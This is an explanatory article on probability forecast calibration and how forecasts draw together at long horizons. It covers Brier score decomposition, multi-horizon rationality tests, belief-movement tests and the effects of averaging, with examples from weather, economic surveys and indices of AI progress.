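# Forecast calibration and the loss of spread at long horizons, in forecasts of AI progress and of the weather

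## What calibration and spread mean

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain in London on Saturday or a 20% chance that an AI system will pass a named test before the end of next year. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so one dry Saturday does not show that the 70% forecast was wrong.

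The horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome (weather forecasters call it the lead time). At a long horizon, a forecaster usually has little information about how one case will differ from the next, so a good forecaster's forecasts for different cases move closer together and towards the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs across a whole class of cases. If it rains in a town on 30 out of 100 November days, the base rate for rain there in November is 30%. The weather forecaster's version of the base rate is climatology, the long-run distribution for a place and date, which covers quantities such as temperature as well as yes/no events. For AI progress, someone first has to choose the class, and different choices give different base rates.

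A prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so people read its price as a probability. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) gives the example of contracts on the US presidential election, which traded near 62 cents on the evening of 5 November 2024. News coverage often reports such a price as a 62% chance, which is right only if the price is calibrated, meaning that contracts at 62 cents pay out about 62% of the time. Whether they do can depend on the subject and on how far off the outcome is.

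### Two meanings of spread

Forecasters use the word "spread" for two different things, which usually move in opposite directions as the horizon grows.

Suppose that on a winter day a forecaster expects 11°C tomorrow, give or take 1 degree, and 8°C ten days from now, give or take 4. The "give or take" is the predictive spread, the width of the distribution she forecasts for one case. It is wider at ten days because more can change in ten days than in one. Over the whole winter, her next-day forecasts might run from −1°C to 14°C, following the weather, while her ten-day forecasts all lie between 5°C and 9°C. The variance across forecasts is how much the forecasts for different cases differ, and it is smaller at ten days.

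Real forecasts behave in the same way. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its model many times, with slight differences between runs, to produce an ensemble. ECMWF's *ENS Mean and Spread*, a page for users of its forecasts, defines ensemble spread as the standard deviation of the runs around their mean, which is roughly their typical distance from it. Jewson, in *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration*, plotted this spread and the standard deviation of the ensemble mean across a year of 51-run forecasts of daily temperature at London's Heathrow airport, after removing the seasonal cycle. As lead time increased, the ensemble spread grew from a very small value, while the ensemble mean varied less from one day's forecast to another's. By eight to ten days, the two standard deviations were roughly equal. Jewson's explanation is that the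 ensemble has to fit inside the range of temperatures that the climate allows, so the mean of a wide ensemble has less room to move than the mean of a narrow one.

Predictive spread tends to grow at longer horizons, but it doesn't always. ECMWF mentions cases where complex storms dominate the first days of a forecast and settled high pressure follows, making the later days more certain. By contrast, Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, derive that variance across the best possible forecasts of a stable quantity must shrink as the horizon lengthens.

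A forecaster can be calibrated and still give little information. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) illustrates this with 10,000 simulated cases. In each case, the computer drew a number, representing the current state of the atmosphere, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 (variance is the standard deviation squared). It then drew the outcome from a second bell curve, centred on that number and also with variance 1. An "ideal" forecaster sees the number and forecasts the second curve exactly. A "climatological" forecaster does not see the number and always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes, a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 2.

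The usual check could not tell the two apart. The ideal forecaster's 50% intervals, the ranges meant to catch half of the outcomes, caught 51.2% of them, and the climatological forecaster's caught 51.3%. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were 1.35 units wide on average and the other's were 1.91. Gneiting and colleagues call this concentration of the forecast distributions sharpness, and they recommend that forecasters be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated. (They also define a stricter kind of calibration that the climatological forecaster fails, but it has no obvious version for real data, where nobody knows the true distribution.)

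In this simulation, spread can mean how much the centres of a forecaster's curves vary from case to case, or how wide each curve is. The ideal forecaster's centres have variance 1, and so does each of its curves. The climatological forecaster's curves all have the same centre, and each has variance 2. The two variances add up to 2 for both forecasters, so the climatological forecaster's lack of variation between cases is matched by the extra variance within each curve.

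### The Brier score and its three parts

For yes/no events the most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability for event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

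The score is also "strictly proper", which means that a forecaster expects a worse score if she states anything other than her best estimate (Siegert, 2013, *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*). If the true chance is p and she states q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and the second term is zero only when q equals p. She therefore gains nothing on average by moving every forecast towards the middle, unless the middle is her best estimate.

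Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. Put the forecasts into groups, so that group k holds nₖ forecasts of probability pₖ, and let oₖ be the share of events in that group that happened. Let ō be the base rate across all N events. Then

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

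Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower values are better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much outcome frequencies differ between groups of cases with different forecasts, and it is zero if every case gets the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on forecasting tournaments, uses uncertainty as the baseline score because a forecaster can get it without effort by stating the base rate every time.

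Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for 100 possible events, 30 of which happen. Far ahead of the date, she cannot tell them apart and gives each one 30%. She is off by 0.7 on the 30 that happen and by 0.3 on the other 70, so her score, the average squared error, is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Close to the date, she knows more. She gives 80% to 30 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 8.6% to the other 70, of which 6 happen. Her score falls to about 0.103.

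She was calibrated both times, but her resolution rose from zero to 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0.086 − 0.3)², or about 0.107, which lowered her Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.103. When forecasts are calibrated, pₖ equals oₖ, so resolution equals the variance across forecasts. The Brier score then equals the average predictive variance. A yes/no event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the questions at 80% and 0.078 for those at 8.6%, and averages about 0.103 over all the questions. Far ahead, all of the 0.21 is variance within individual cases, and about half of it has become variance between cases by the time the date is close.

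A forecaster with some resolution can still score worse than the lazy forecaster. Siegert gives an artificial example that also has a base rate of 30%. The true chance of each event is equally likely to be 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%, and the forecaster states it correctly except that she says 100% whenever it is 55%. That overconfidence gives her a reliability term of 0.034, which outweighs her resolution of 0.029, so she scores about 0.215 and loses to the lazy forecaster.

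In the same example, Siegert drew 250 forecasts at a time, repeated this 100 times, and found that the standard estimates of reliability and resolution were both too high by about 0.003 on average, roughly a tenth of their true values. Chance alone makes the frequencies in each group differ a little from the forecasts and from one another, so a short record of forecasts will tend to look both worse calibrated and more informative than it is. Almost all of this applies beyond the Brier score, since *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the three-way split to every strictly proper score.

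*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Vieira, 2026) splits the Brier score into three terms, in a way that might suggest that more variance across forecasts is simply better. The first term is the squared difference between the standard deviation of the forecasts and that of the outcomes. It is zero for a perfect forecaster, whose forecasts vary as much as the outcomes do. The second term depends on how strongly forecasts and outcomes are correlated, and the third on whether their averages match.

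Suppose the far-ahead forecaster, who knows nothing about the individual questions, tries to match that variance anyway. She picks 30 questions at random, gives them 100%, and gives the rest 0%. The first term drops to zero and the second is 0.42 on average, so she does twice as badly as she would by giving every question 30%. Weather forecasters have the same problem. According to ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth*, the errors of a single model run level off at long range near the difference between two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere, well above the error of forecasting the climatological average.

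For quantities such as temperature or wind speed, the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(y) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most y, and x is the actual outcome, then CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy, where 1{y ≥ x} is 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most y", integrated over every possible y. The CRPS has the same units as the quantity being forecast, lower is better, and for a forecast of a single value it reduces to the absolute error. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster averaged 0.56 and the climatological one 0.78, so the CRPS separates the two forecasters whose intervals had looked equally good. *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, an ECMWF memorandum, uses the CRPS to define that horizon as the lead time at which an ensemble stops being more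 skilful than climatology.

### The calibration slope

The reliability term shows that forecasts are miscalibrated but not in which direction. For that, Le and many others use logistic recalibration, which fits this line to a set of past forecasts and outcomes:

logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p)

The logit, or log-odds, of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). It is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below. In the formula, p is the forecast, p′ is the probability that best fits what happened, and b is the calibration slope. When a is near zero, a slope above 1 means the forecasts were too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme. In Le's data, most kinds of market have slopes above 1 when the outcome is more than a month away.

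Suppose the forecaster close to the date has the same information but is too cautious, and halves all her log-odds. Her 80% becomes 66.7% and her 8.6% becomes 23.4%. The fitted line has a = 0 and b = 2, and doubling the log-odds restores the original forecasts exactly. But applying the same doubling to the far-ahead forecasts turns every 30% into 15.5%, while 30 of the 100 events still happen.

| Forecasts for the 100 questions | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
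|---|---|---|---|
| Far ahead: 30% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Far ahead, log-odds doubled: 15.5% for all | 0.021 | 0 | 0.231 |
| Close to the date: 80% and 8.6% | 0 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
| Close to the date, too cautious: 66.7% and 23.4% | 0.021 | 0.107 | 0.124 |

Caution makes forecasts less reliable but doesn't reduce their resolution, so a formula can correct them afterwards. Such a formula can't add resolution to forecasts that are all the same.

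The condition on a matters because the slope measures crowding around 50%, whereas long-horizon forecasts tend to crowd around the base rate. If the cautious forecaster had pulled her log-odds halfway towards 30% instead of halfway towards 50%, the fit would again give b = 2, but with a at about 0.85. From that intercept alone, a reader might conclude that she underestimates the probability of every event, though most of her forecasts would be too high. Le reports both numbers because the slope is easiest to interpret when the intercept is small.

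If a forecaster's long-horizon forecasts all lie between 25% and 35%, the forecaster may have no information that distinguishes the cases, or may have some but not fully use it. Readers can't tell which is true until the outcomes are known.

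## Theory: why good forecasts draw together as the horizon grows

Suppose a forecaster has to give a single number for next year's inflation, and the penalty is the square of her error. Her best forecast is the conditional mean, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities given what she knows. If that mean is m and she states g instead, her expected penalty rises by (g − m)². For a yes/no event, the conditional mean is the event's probability and the squared error is the Brier score, so the results below also cover probability forecasts.

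### The variance identity

The errors of such a forecaster average zero whatever she forecasts. If outcomes tended to come in above her high forecasts, she could do better by raising them, so they would not have been conditional means. Her forecasts are therefore uncorrelated with her errors. Each outcome is the forecast plus the error, and the variances of uncorrelated quantities add up:

Var(outcome) = Var(forecast) + mean squared error

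For a stable quantity, the variance of the outcome doesn't depend on who makes the forecast or how early. The other two terms, the variance across forecasts and the mean squared error, depend on the forecaster's information. A forecaster one day ahead remembers everything she knew five days ahead. She could repeat her old forecast, so her best forecast can't have a larger mean squared error than that one. The error therefore stays the same or rises as the horizon grows, and because the two terms add up to the fixed variance of the outcome, the variance across forecasts stays the same or falls. With no information about individual cases, every forecast is the long-run mean, and the mean squared error equals the variance of the outcome.

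The identity holds for forecasts of the average, not for realistic examples of what might happen. A single run of a weather model resembles one outcome drawn at random from the forecast distribution. Such draws vary as much as the outcomes do but have twice the mean squared error of the best forecast, like the random 100% and 0% forecasts in the previous section. Training a weather model to minimise squared error pushes its output towards the average, so its long-range maps tend to be smoother than real weather.

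### A series that returns to its mean

If a quantity has mean 0 and variance 1, and each value is 0.8 times the one before plus a random shock, then on average a fraction 0.8ʰ of today's departure from the mean remains after h steps. The best forecast is therefore 0.8ʰ times today's value, and the variance across forecasts is 0.8²ʰ.

| Steps ahead | Forecast if today's value is 2 | Variance across forecasts | Mean squared error |
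|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If one forecaster sees a value of 2 and another sees −2, their forecasts should differ by 3.2 one step ahead but by only 0.43 ten steps ahead.

A forecaster who ignores this and repeats today's value does almost as well at first, with a mean squared error of 0.40 at one step against the best possible 0.36. At ten steps her error is 1.79, while forecasting the mean every time gives an error of 1. Her forecasts still have all their variance, but most of it is now unrelated to the outcome.

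### Testing forecasts made at several horizons

Patton and Timmermann turned these relationships into tests of forecasts of the same quantity at several horizons. As the horizon grows, the mean squared error should not fall and the variance of the forecasts should not rise. The covariance between forecasts and outcomes should not rise either, since for the best forecasts it equals the variance of the forecasts.

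Another test uses revisions, the changes from an early forecast to a later one. The variance of a good forecaster's revisions is at most twice their covariance with the outcome. If each revision is the sum of real news and unrelated noise, forecasts break this limit when the noise has more variance than the news.

Some of these tests work before anyone knows the outcome, because they can use the shortest-horizon forecast in its place. This is useful in economics, where statistical agencies often revise figures such as GDP by large amounts.

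The more common test, the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, usually takes one horizon at a time. It fits a straight line to outcomes against forecasts, and the forecasts pass if the intercept is close to 0 and the slope is close to 1. Patton and Timmermann show that poor forecasts can pass. In the series above, suppose a forecaster halves her one-step forecasts and adds random noise with variance 0.16. The variance of her forecasts and their covariance with the outcomes are then both 0.32, so the slope is exactly 1, but her mean squared error rises from 0.36 to 0.68. If her two-step forecasts are still the best possible, their variance is 0.41, which is higher than the 0.32 of her one-step forecasts, so a test that compares variances across horizons can detect the problem.

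The regression can also detect errors that the variance test misses. If she halves her forecasts at every horizon and adds no noise, the variance across forecasts still falls as the horizon grows, but the slope is 2. So long-horizon forecasts that are closer together than short-horizon ones may still be too close together.

Patton and Timmermann applied the tests to the Greenbook, the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts of the US economy. They used 79 quarters from the early 1980s to 2000, with forecasts for the current quarter and up to five quarters ahead. The ordinary regression at the shortest horizon found nothing wrong with the forecasts of GDP growth, consumer price inflation or the GDP deflator (a broader price index). The multi-horizon tests found problems with all three:

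- For the deflator, the variance across forecasts rose with the horizon. If the forecasts had been optimal, chance would produce so strong a violation less than 3% of the time.
- For consumer prices, the variance rose and then fell. That pattern alone could easily have been chance, but the revisions varied too much for how well they predicted the outcome.
- For GDP growth, the variance fell as it should, but the forecasts at different horizons were inconsistent with one another in a regression that used the revisions.

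The results depend somewhat on the period studied. When Patton and Timmermann added ten quarters for which some horizons were missing, the deflator forecasts no longer failed the variance test, and the ordinary regression now rejected both sets of inflation forecasts. Croushore's *Comment* (2012) criticised Patton and Timmermann for not examining how sensitive their results were to the choice of sub-sample. Central banks often base their forecasts on an assumed path for interest rates. Such a forecast may differ from the bank's best guess, in which case the theory doesn't strictly apply.

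Changes in volatility can also make good forecasts look bad. US growth became much steadier around 1984, so a forecast made in 1982 for 1983 could have a larger expected error than one made at the same time for 1985. Patton and Timmermann deal with this by comparing early and late forecasts of the same quarters. The variance of forecast errors also changes in more recent data. In *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors*, Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2018) estimated the uncertainty of US survey forecasts more accurately by allowing for such changes than by assuming a constant variance.

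When the variance of forecasts rises with the horizon, the cause may be a poor model. In one of Patton and Timmermann's examples, neighbouring values of a series have a correlation of 0.5, while values two steps apart have a correlation of 0.85. If a forecaster uses only the latest value, the variance of her forecasts is 25% of the series' variance at one step ahead and 72% at two. When the date is one step away, she would do better to keep her two-step forecast than to replace it with one based on the latest value.

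### How far ahead forecasts contain information

In the series with persistence 0.8, the forecast contains some information at every horizon, but almost none after ten steps. Breitung and Knüppel (2017), in *How far can we forecast?*, propose tests for the longest horizon at which a forecast is still informative. They call a forecast uninformative if its mean squared error is at least as large as the variance of the outcome, so forecasting the long-run mean would do at least as well.

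Their more reliable test fits a line to outcomes against forecasts, first at the shortest horizon and then at each longer one, and checks whether the slope is clearly above zero. The estimate is the last horizon before the slope first fails this check. The test needs only forecasts and outcomes, so it works for surveys where nobody knows how the respondents made their forecasts.

The test may fail to detect information at a given horizon only because the record is too short. Breitung and Knüppel simulated a series with persistence 0.8, for which forecasts at every horizon are informative in principle. The test detected information four steps ahead in only half of the simulations with 50 forecasts, and in 78% of those with 100.

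The same simulations show that a base rate calculated with hindsight can be hard to beat. At four steps, the best forecast has a mean squared error of 83% of the long-run variance. But when the ratio was measured from 50 forecasts, it averaged 101%, as if the forecasts were worthless. Most of the difference comes from the benchmark, which is the mean of the same 50 outcomes. A slow-moving series can stay above or below its long-run mean for much of a short record, so the outcomes lie closer to their own average than to the long-run mean, which is the most a forecaster could have known in advance.

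Breitung and Knüppel then tested average forecasts from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters, for eight economies between 1996 and 2016. For quarterly GDP growth, the longest informative horizon was between one and five quarters, with a median of two. For annual inflation the median was three quarters, but much of that is due to how annual inflation is calculated. Inflation over the year to a date two quarters away includes price changes that have already happened, so forecasters can beat the long-run mean at that horizon without predicting anything. The US inflation forecasts made during 2016 settled at about 2.3% at the longer horizons, close to the average of 2.27% over the whole evaluation period.

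### Do forecasters report more uncertainty at longer horizons?

The identity also implies that the predictive spread should shrink, on average, as the date gets closer. Clements, Rich and Tracy tested this in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters* (2024), using two quarterly surveys, one run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and the other by the European Central Bank. Respondents assign probabilities to ranges of growth or inflation, so each answer has a spread as well as a central estimate. The researchers tracked individual respondents across four forecasts of the same year's figure, one made in each quarter of that year.

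Most respondents became more certain as the year went on. Across the surveys, variables and measures of width, the tests rejected a steady decline in uncertainty for at most 17% of respondents. The tests used a 10% significance level, so chance could produce some of those rejections. But each person supplied few complete years, in some cases only seven, and tests on so little data can miss real violations. Some people also gave consistently wider distributions than others, a difference these tests do not detect.

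An earlier study by Sebastiano Manzan used similar data and concluded that most forecasters revised their uncertainty irrationally. Clements and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Manzan's test, which he adapted from a regression designed for point forecasts, where revisions should be unpredictable. Revisions to uncertainty are predictable because forecasters know they will learn more before the target date, so even optimal variance forecasts can fail the test.

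### Quantities with a trend

An index of AI capability that keeps rising has no fixed mean to return to. If it has climbed steadily from 0 to 40 in four years, its average level so far is about 20, but no one should expect it to fall back there.

A simple model of such an index is a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is a constant growth rate plus a random shock. Suppose the shocks have a standard deviation σ of 4 points, and a forecaster has seen n = 4 years of data, with average growth of 10 points a year. Her best forecast for h years ahead is today's level plus 10h. The variance of her error has two parts:

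error variance = hσ² + h²σ²/n

The first part comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out, so the variance of their sum grows only in proportion to h. The second part comes from the error in her estimate of the growth rate. If that estimate is 2 points a year too high, her forecast will be 2 points too high after one year and 20 points too high after ten. This error grows in proportion to h, so its variance grows with the square of h.

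| Years ahead | Forecast rise | Variance from shocks | Variance from the growth estimate | Standard deviation of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 32 | 16 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 40 | 64 | 64 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 160 | 400 | 23.7 |

Future shocks and uncertainty about the growth rate contribute equally to forecast uncertainty when the horizon is as long as the data record. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the growth rate contributes more.

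Forecasts of different trending quantities can also move apart as the horizon grows. Suppose the forecaster follows many such indices, whose measured growth averages 10 points a year and ranges from 6 to 14. If she extends each trend, she forecasts that the fastest index will gain 8 points more than the slowest in one year and 80 points more in ten.

She can still use a base rate, but it has to be for growth. With four years of data, luck gives each measured growth rate an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the true growth rates also vary between indices with a standard deviation of 2, then on average half of any departure from the group's mean is luck. The mean here is 10 points a year, so she should forecast growth of 12 for the index that measured 14, and 8 for the one that measured 6. Because her growth forecasts are now closer together, the gap between her forecasts of the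 level after ten years is 40 points instead of 80, though it still widens with the horizon.

Estimating a base rate of growth requires choosing a reference period, and that choice can affect the forecast more than anything in the formula. If the first index grew by 10 points a year over the past four years but by only 5 a year over the past twelve, the forecast rise over ten years is either 100 or 50 points, a gap of about twice the standard deviation in the table. A longer period gives a more precise average, but this helps only if past and current growth come from the same process. The formula assumes that they do, so it understates the uncertainty when growth can permanently speed up or slow down.

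For yes/no questions about a trending quantity, a longer horizon need not bring the probability closer to 50% or to any other fixed number. For example, if the errors follow a bell curve, the model's probability that the index will be at least 50 points above today's level is under 2% for three years from now, 50% for five years and about 98% for ten. Pulling the ten-year forecast towards 50% just because it is far off would make it worse.

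Patton and Timmermann show that the variance identity still holds for a trending quantity if the target date stays fixed. Across many possible histories of an index with a known starting level and growth rate, and the same shocks as before, the value after ten years has variance 160. Forecasts of that value made in year three of each history have variance 48, and their errors have variance 112. By year eight the forecasts have variance 128 and the errors 32. Earlier forecasts for the same date are closer together, even though the index never returns to a mean.

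To find how far ahead a trending series is predictable, Breitung and Knüppel apply their tests to its changes from one period to the next. By these tests, a forecaster is informative only if she predicts which periods will have unusually fast or slow growth. Someone who just extends the average trend may therefore fail the tests even if she forecasts the level well for years.

### How much a forecast should move

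The same mathematics applies to one question followed over time. Denain and Steinhardt, in *Beliefs Across Time*, use the example of a forecaster who gives the chance of rain on Friday. If she says 80% every Monday and 20% every Tuesday, she can't be calibrated on both days. She can be if she says 50% every Monday, then 60% on half of the Tuesdays and 40% on the rest. If she expects Tuesday's news to lower her forecast on average, she should already have lowered it on Monday. Her forecasts should therefore form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals the current one.

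Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive from this how much a probability should move. They define movement as the sum of squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If the probability goes from p to q, the difference between the two is

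(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

On average q equals p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with a forecast of whether two coin tosses will both be heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty. This result is connected to the identity because, when forecasts all start at the base rate, their expected movement up to any date equals the variance across them on that date.

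The equality can help identify forecasts that are too cautious or too extreme. The cautious forecaster in the previous section, who said 66.7% and 23.4% when 80% and 8.6% were right, had an average uncertainty of 0.192. When the outcomes arrived and her probabilities moved to 0% or 100%, the average movement was 0.124, or 65% of what her forecasts implied. If she had stated the right probabilities, the two numbers would have matched. Forecasts that are too extreme give a ratio of movement to uncertainty above 1.

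The forecasts on a single question are sometimes enough to show that a forecaster moves too much. For a rational forecaster who starts at 50%, the expected total movement is only 0.25, and the chance that it exceeds 2.69 is at most 5%. Denain and Steinhardt use a related theorem to show that a calibrated forecast has less than a one-in-a-million chance of crossing between 20% and 80% ten or more times.

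Too little movement is harder to detect than too much. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before the election. His chance of winning rises slightly each day he doesn't make one. If it starts at 50%, half the time it rises gradually to 100%, with almost no movement by their measure, and half the time it suddenly drops to zero. A single smooth path therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster moves too little. Showing that takes forecasts on many questions.

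Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average their probabilities moved 20% more than they should have. Random noise in reported beliefs could explain this only if it were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a belief of 50%. The tendency was also partly individual, since people who moved too much in the first half of a year were more likely to do so in the second.

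The ratio was closer to 1 in other data. An algorithm's estimates of baseball teams' chances of winning during a game moved 7% too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. These ratios are averages, so forecasts that move too little can offset forecasts that move too much in the same data.

### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

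A forecaster can be calibrated and still fail the movement test, because calibration depends on how forecasts compare with outcomes, not on how they change from day to day. Suppose she bases each day's forecast only on that day's evidence and forgets everything earlier. Each forecast can be right given that day's evidence, while her probabilities keep swinging back and forth.

A forecaster can also pass tests of internal consistency while knowing nothing about the world. Patton and Timmermann point out that someone could invent a series on a computer, forecast it perfectly rationally and present the results as forecasts of inflation. The variance across those forecasts would fall with the horizon as it should, so they would pass a test that uses only forecasts. The economist William Nordhaus made the same point in 1987, using the example of a baboon wired to a random-number generator, in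 a passage that Clements and colleagues quote.

Checking forecasts against outcomes catches the baboon, but it doesn't always show when a forecaster has missed useful evidence. Augenblick and Rabin note that a person who never sees a piece of evidence, or ignores it, still satisfies their equality. So does a forecaster who gives every question the correct base rate until the answer is known. We can find out whether she could have told the cases apart only by comparing her with a forecaster who used more information.

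Coherence doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of a trend either. If one person assumes that an AI index will grow by 5 points a year and another assumes 10, their initial ten-year forecasts will be 50 points apart, even if both revise them sensibly as each new value arrives. Only the index's later values, or a better argument about growth, can show which forecast is closer.

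## Theory: what averaging forecasts does to their spread

Many published forecasts combine the estimates of several people or models, usually by averaging them. Averaging moves the forecasts for different cases closer together, as a longer horizon does. With averaging, this happens because the individual estimates may contain quite a lot of information between them, and the average loses part of it.

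### Two people who both say 75%

Two people start by giving an event a 50% chance. Each then sees a different piece of evidence, which is three times as likely to turn up if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. The odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, so each person now says 75%, and the average is 75%. Someone who saw both pieces would multiply the odds by three twice, giving 9:1, or 90%. (This assumes that the pieces are independent: once we know whether the event happens, seeing one doesn't help to predict the other.)

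The same thing happens when the evidence makes an event three times less likely. If the two people answer many questions with evidence of both kinds, each of them always says 75% or 25%. They agree on 62.5% of the questions, and on those the combined evidence supports 90% or 10%. On the rest, it supports 50%.

| Forecast | Variance across forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.063 | 0.188 |
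| Average of the two | 0.039 | 0.164 |
| Both pieces of evidence combined | 0.100 | 0.150 |

The average scores better than either person alone, but its forecasts vary less than a single person's. Somebody with all the evidence would make forecasts that vary more than a single person's.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated, unless the forecasts are all the same. The average is under-confident, meaning too close to the base rate. This follows from the variance identity. For a calibrated forecaster, the covariance between forecasts and outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts, so the covariance between the average forecast and the outcomes equals the average of the individual variances. The variance of the average forecast is smaller, because differences between forecasters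 partly cancel out. The slope of a line fitted to outcomes against the average forecast is the covariance divided by this variance, so it is above 1. In the example the slope is 0.0625/0.039, or 1.6, so an average forecast of 75%, which is 25 points above the base rate of 50%, corresponds to a probability of 50 + 1.6 × 25 = 90%.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extends the result to quantities such as GDP growth. It also shows that the best combination of a group's forecasts would vary at least as much as the forecasts of its most variable member. A weighted average can't vary more than that member's forecasts, and it normally varies less. The median also tends to vary too little.

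### Averaging whole distributions

Suppose two forecasters give bell curves with variance 1, one with mean 0 and the other with mean 2. An equal mixture of the two has mean 1 and variance 2. Half of that variance comes from the variance of the original curves, and half from the distance between their means. Disagreement between forecasters therefore widens the average distribution, although it makes the average probability of a single event more moderate.

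Whether 2 is the right variance depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of them has the right model and nobody knows which, the mixture is correct. But suppose the outcome is the sum of three independent parts, each with mean 0 and variance 0.5. The first forecaster sees that the first part is 0, the second sees that the second part is an unusually high 2, and nobody sees the third. Their forecasts are then the two curves above. Someone who knew what both of them knew would forecast a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5, which gives a 99.8% chance that the outcome is above zero. The mixture gives 74%, so it is too moderate about this event as well as too wide.

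In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved a general version of this result. The proof uses the probability that each forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. If the forecasts are too wide, outcomes fall near the middle too often and the variance is lower. For an averaged distribution, each probability is the average of the individual forecasters' probabilities, and averaging reduces the variance when those differ. So an average of differing calibrated distributions is too wide.

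In practice, people and models often give distributions that are too narrow. The extra width from averaging can partly or wholly correct this overconfidence, which Gneiting and Ranjan think helps to explain why averaging works so well.

If the average is still too wide, a formula can narrow it. The beta-transformed pool, which *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies to weather forecasts from two sources, is

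G(y) = B[wF₁(y) + (1 − w)F₂(y)]

F₁(y) and F₂(y) are the two forecasters' probabilities that the outcome will be at most y, w is the weight on the first, and B is the cumulative beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. If both parameters are 1, the formula gives the plain average. If they are equal and above 1, the formula moves the cumulative probabilities away from 50%, which narrows the distribution. Using it requires estimating the weight and parameters from past forecasts. According to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), this method and a simpler adjustment of the spread both corrected the excess width in forecasts of stock returns and daily temperature.

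### What the median hides

Suppose five forecasters give the chance that an index of AI capability will double within a year as 1%, 1%, 2%, 20% and 40%. The median is 2% and the mean is 12.8%. If the last two forecasters had said 3% and 4%, the median would still be 2%, but the mean would be 2.2%. A reader who sees only the median can't tell whether all five forecasters think doubling is very unlikely or whether two of them give it a chance of 20% or more.

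The same can happen with ranges. If the five forecasters put the top of their 90% intervals at 20, 22, 25, 80 and 100 points, the median is 25, even though two of them may expect a much higher outcome. For a trending index, a median range can therefore leave out much of the group's disagreement about growth rates. An advantage of the median is that one careless answer of 99% barely changes it.

### Extremizing

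Extremizing means moving a combined probability away from 50%, or from the base rate, to undo the compression. The usual formula is

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which is the same as multiplying the log-odds by a. With a = 2, 75% becomes 90%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) argues that two effects make averages too moderate. One is random error near the ends of the scale. If the best estimate is 90%, a forecaster can err upwards by at most 10 points but downwards by as much as 90, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median is not affected if errors in the two directions are equally common.

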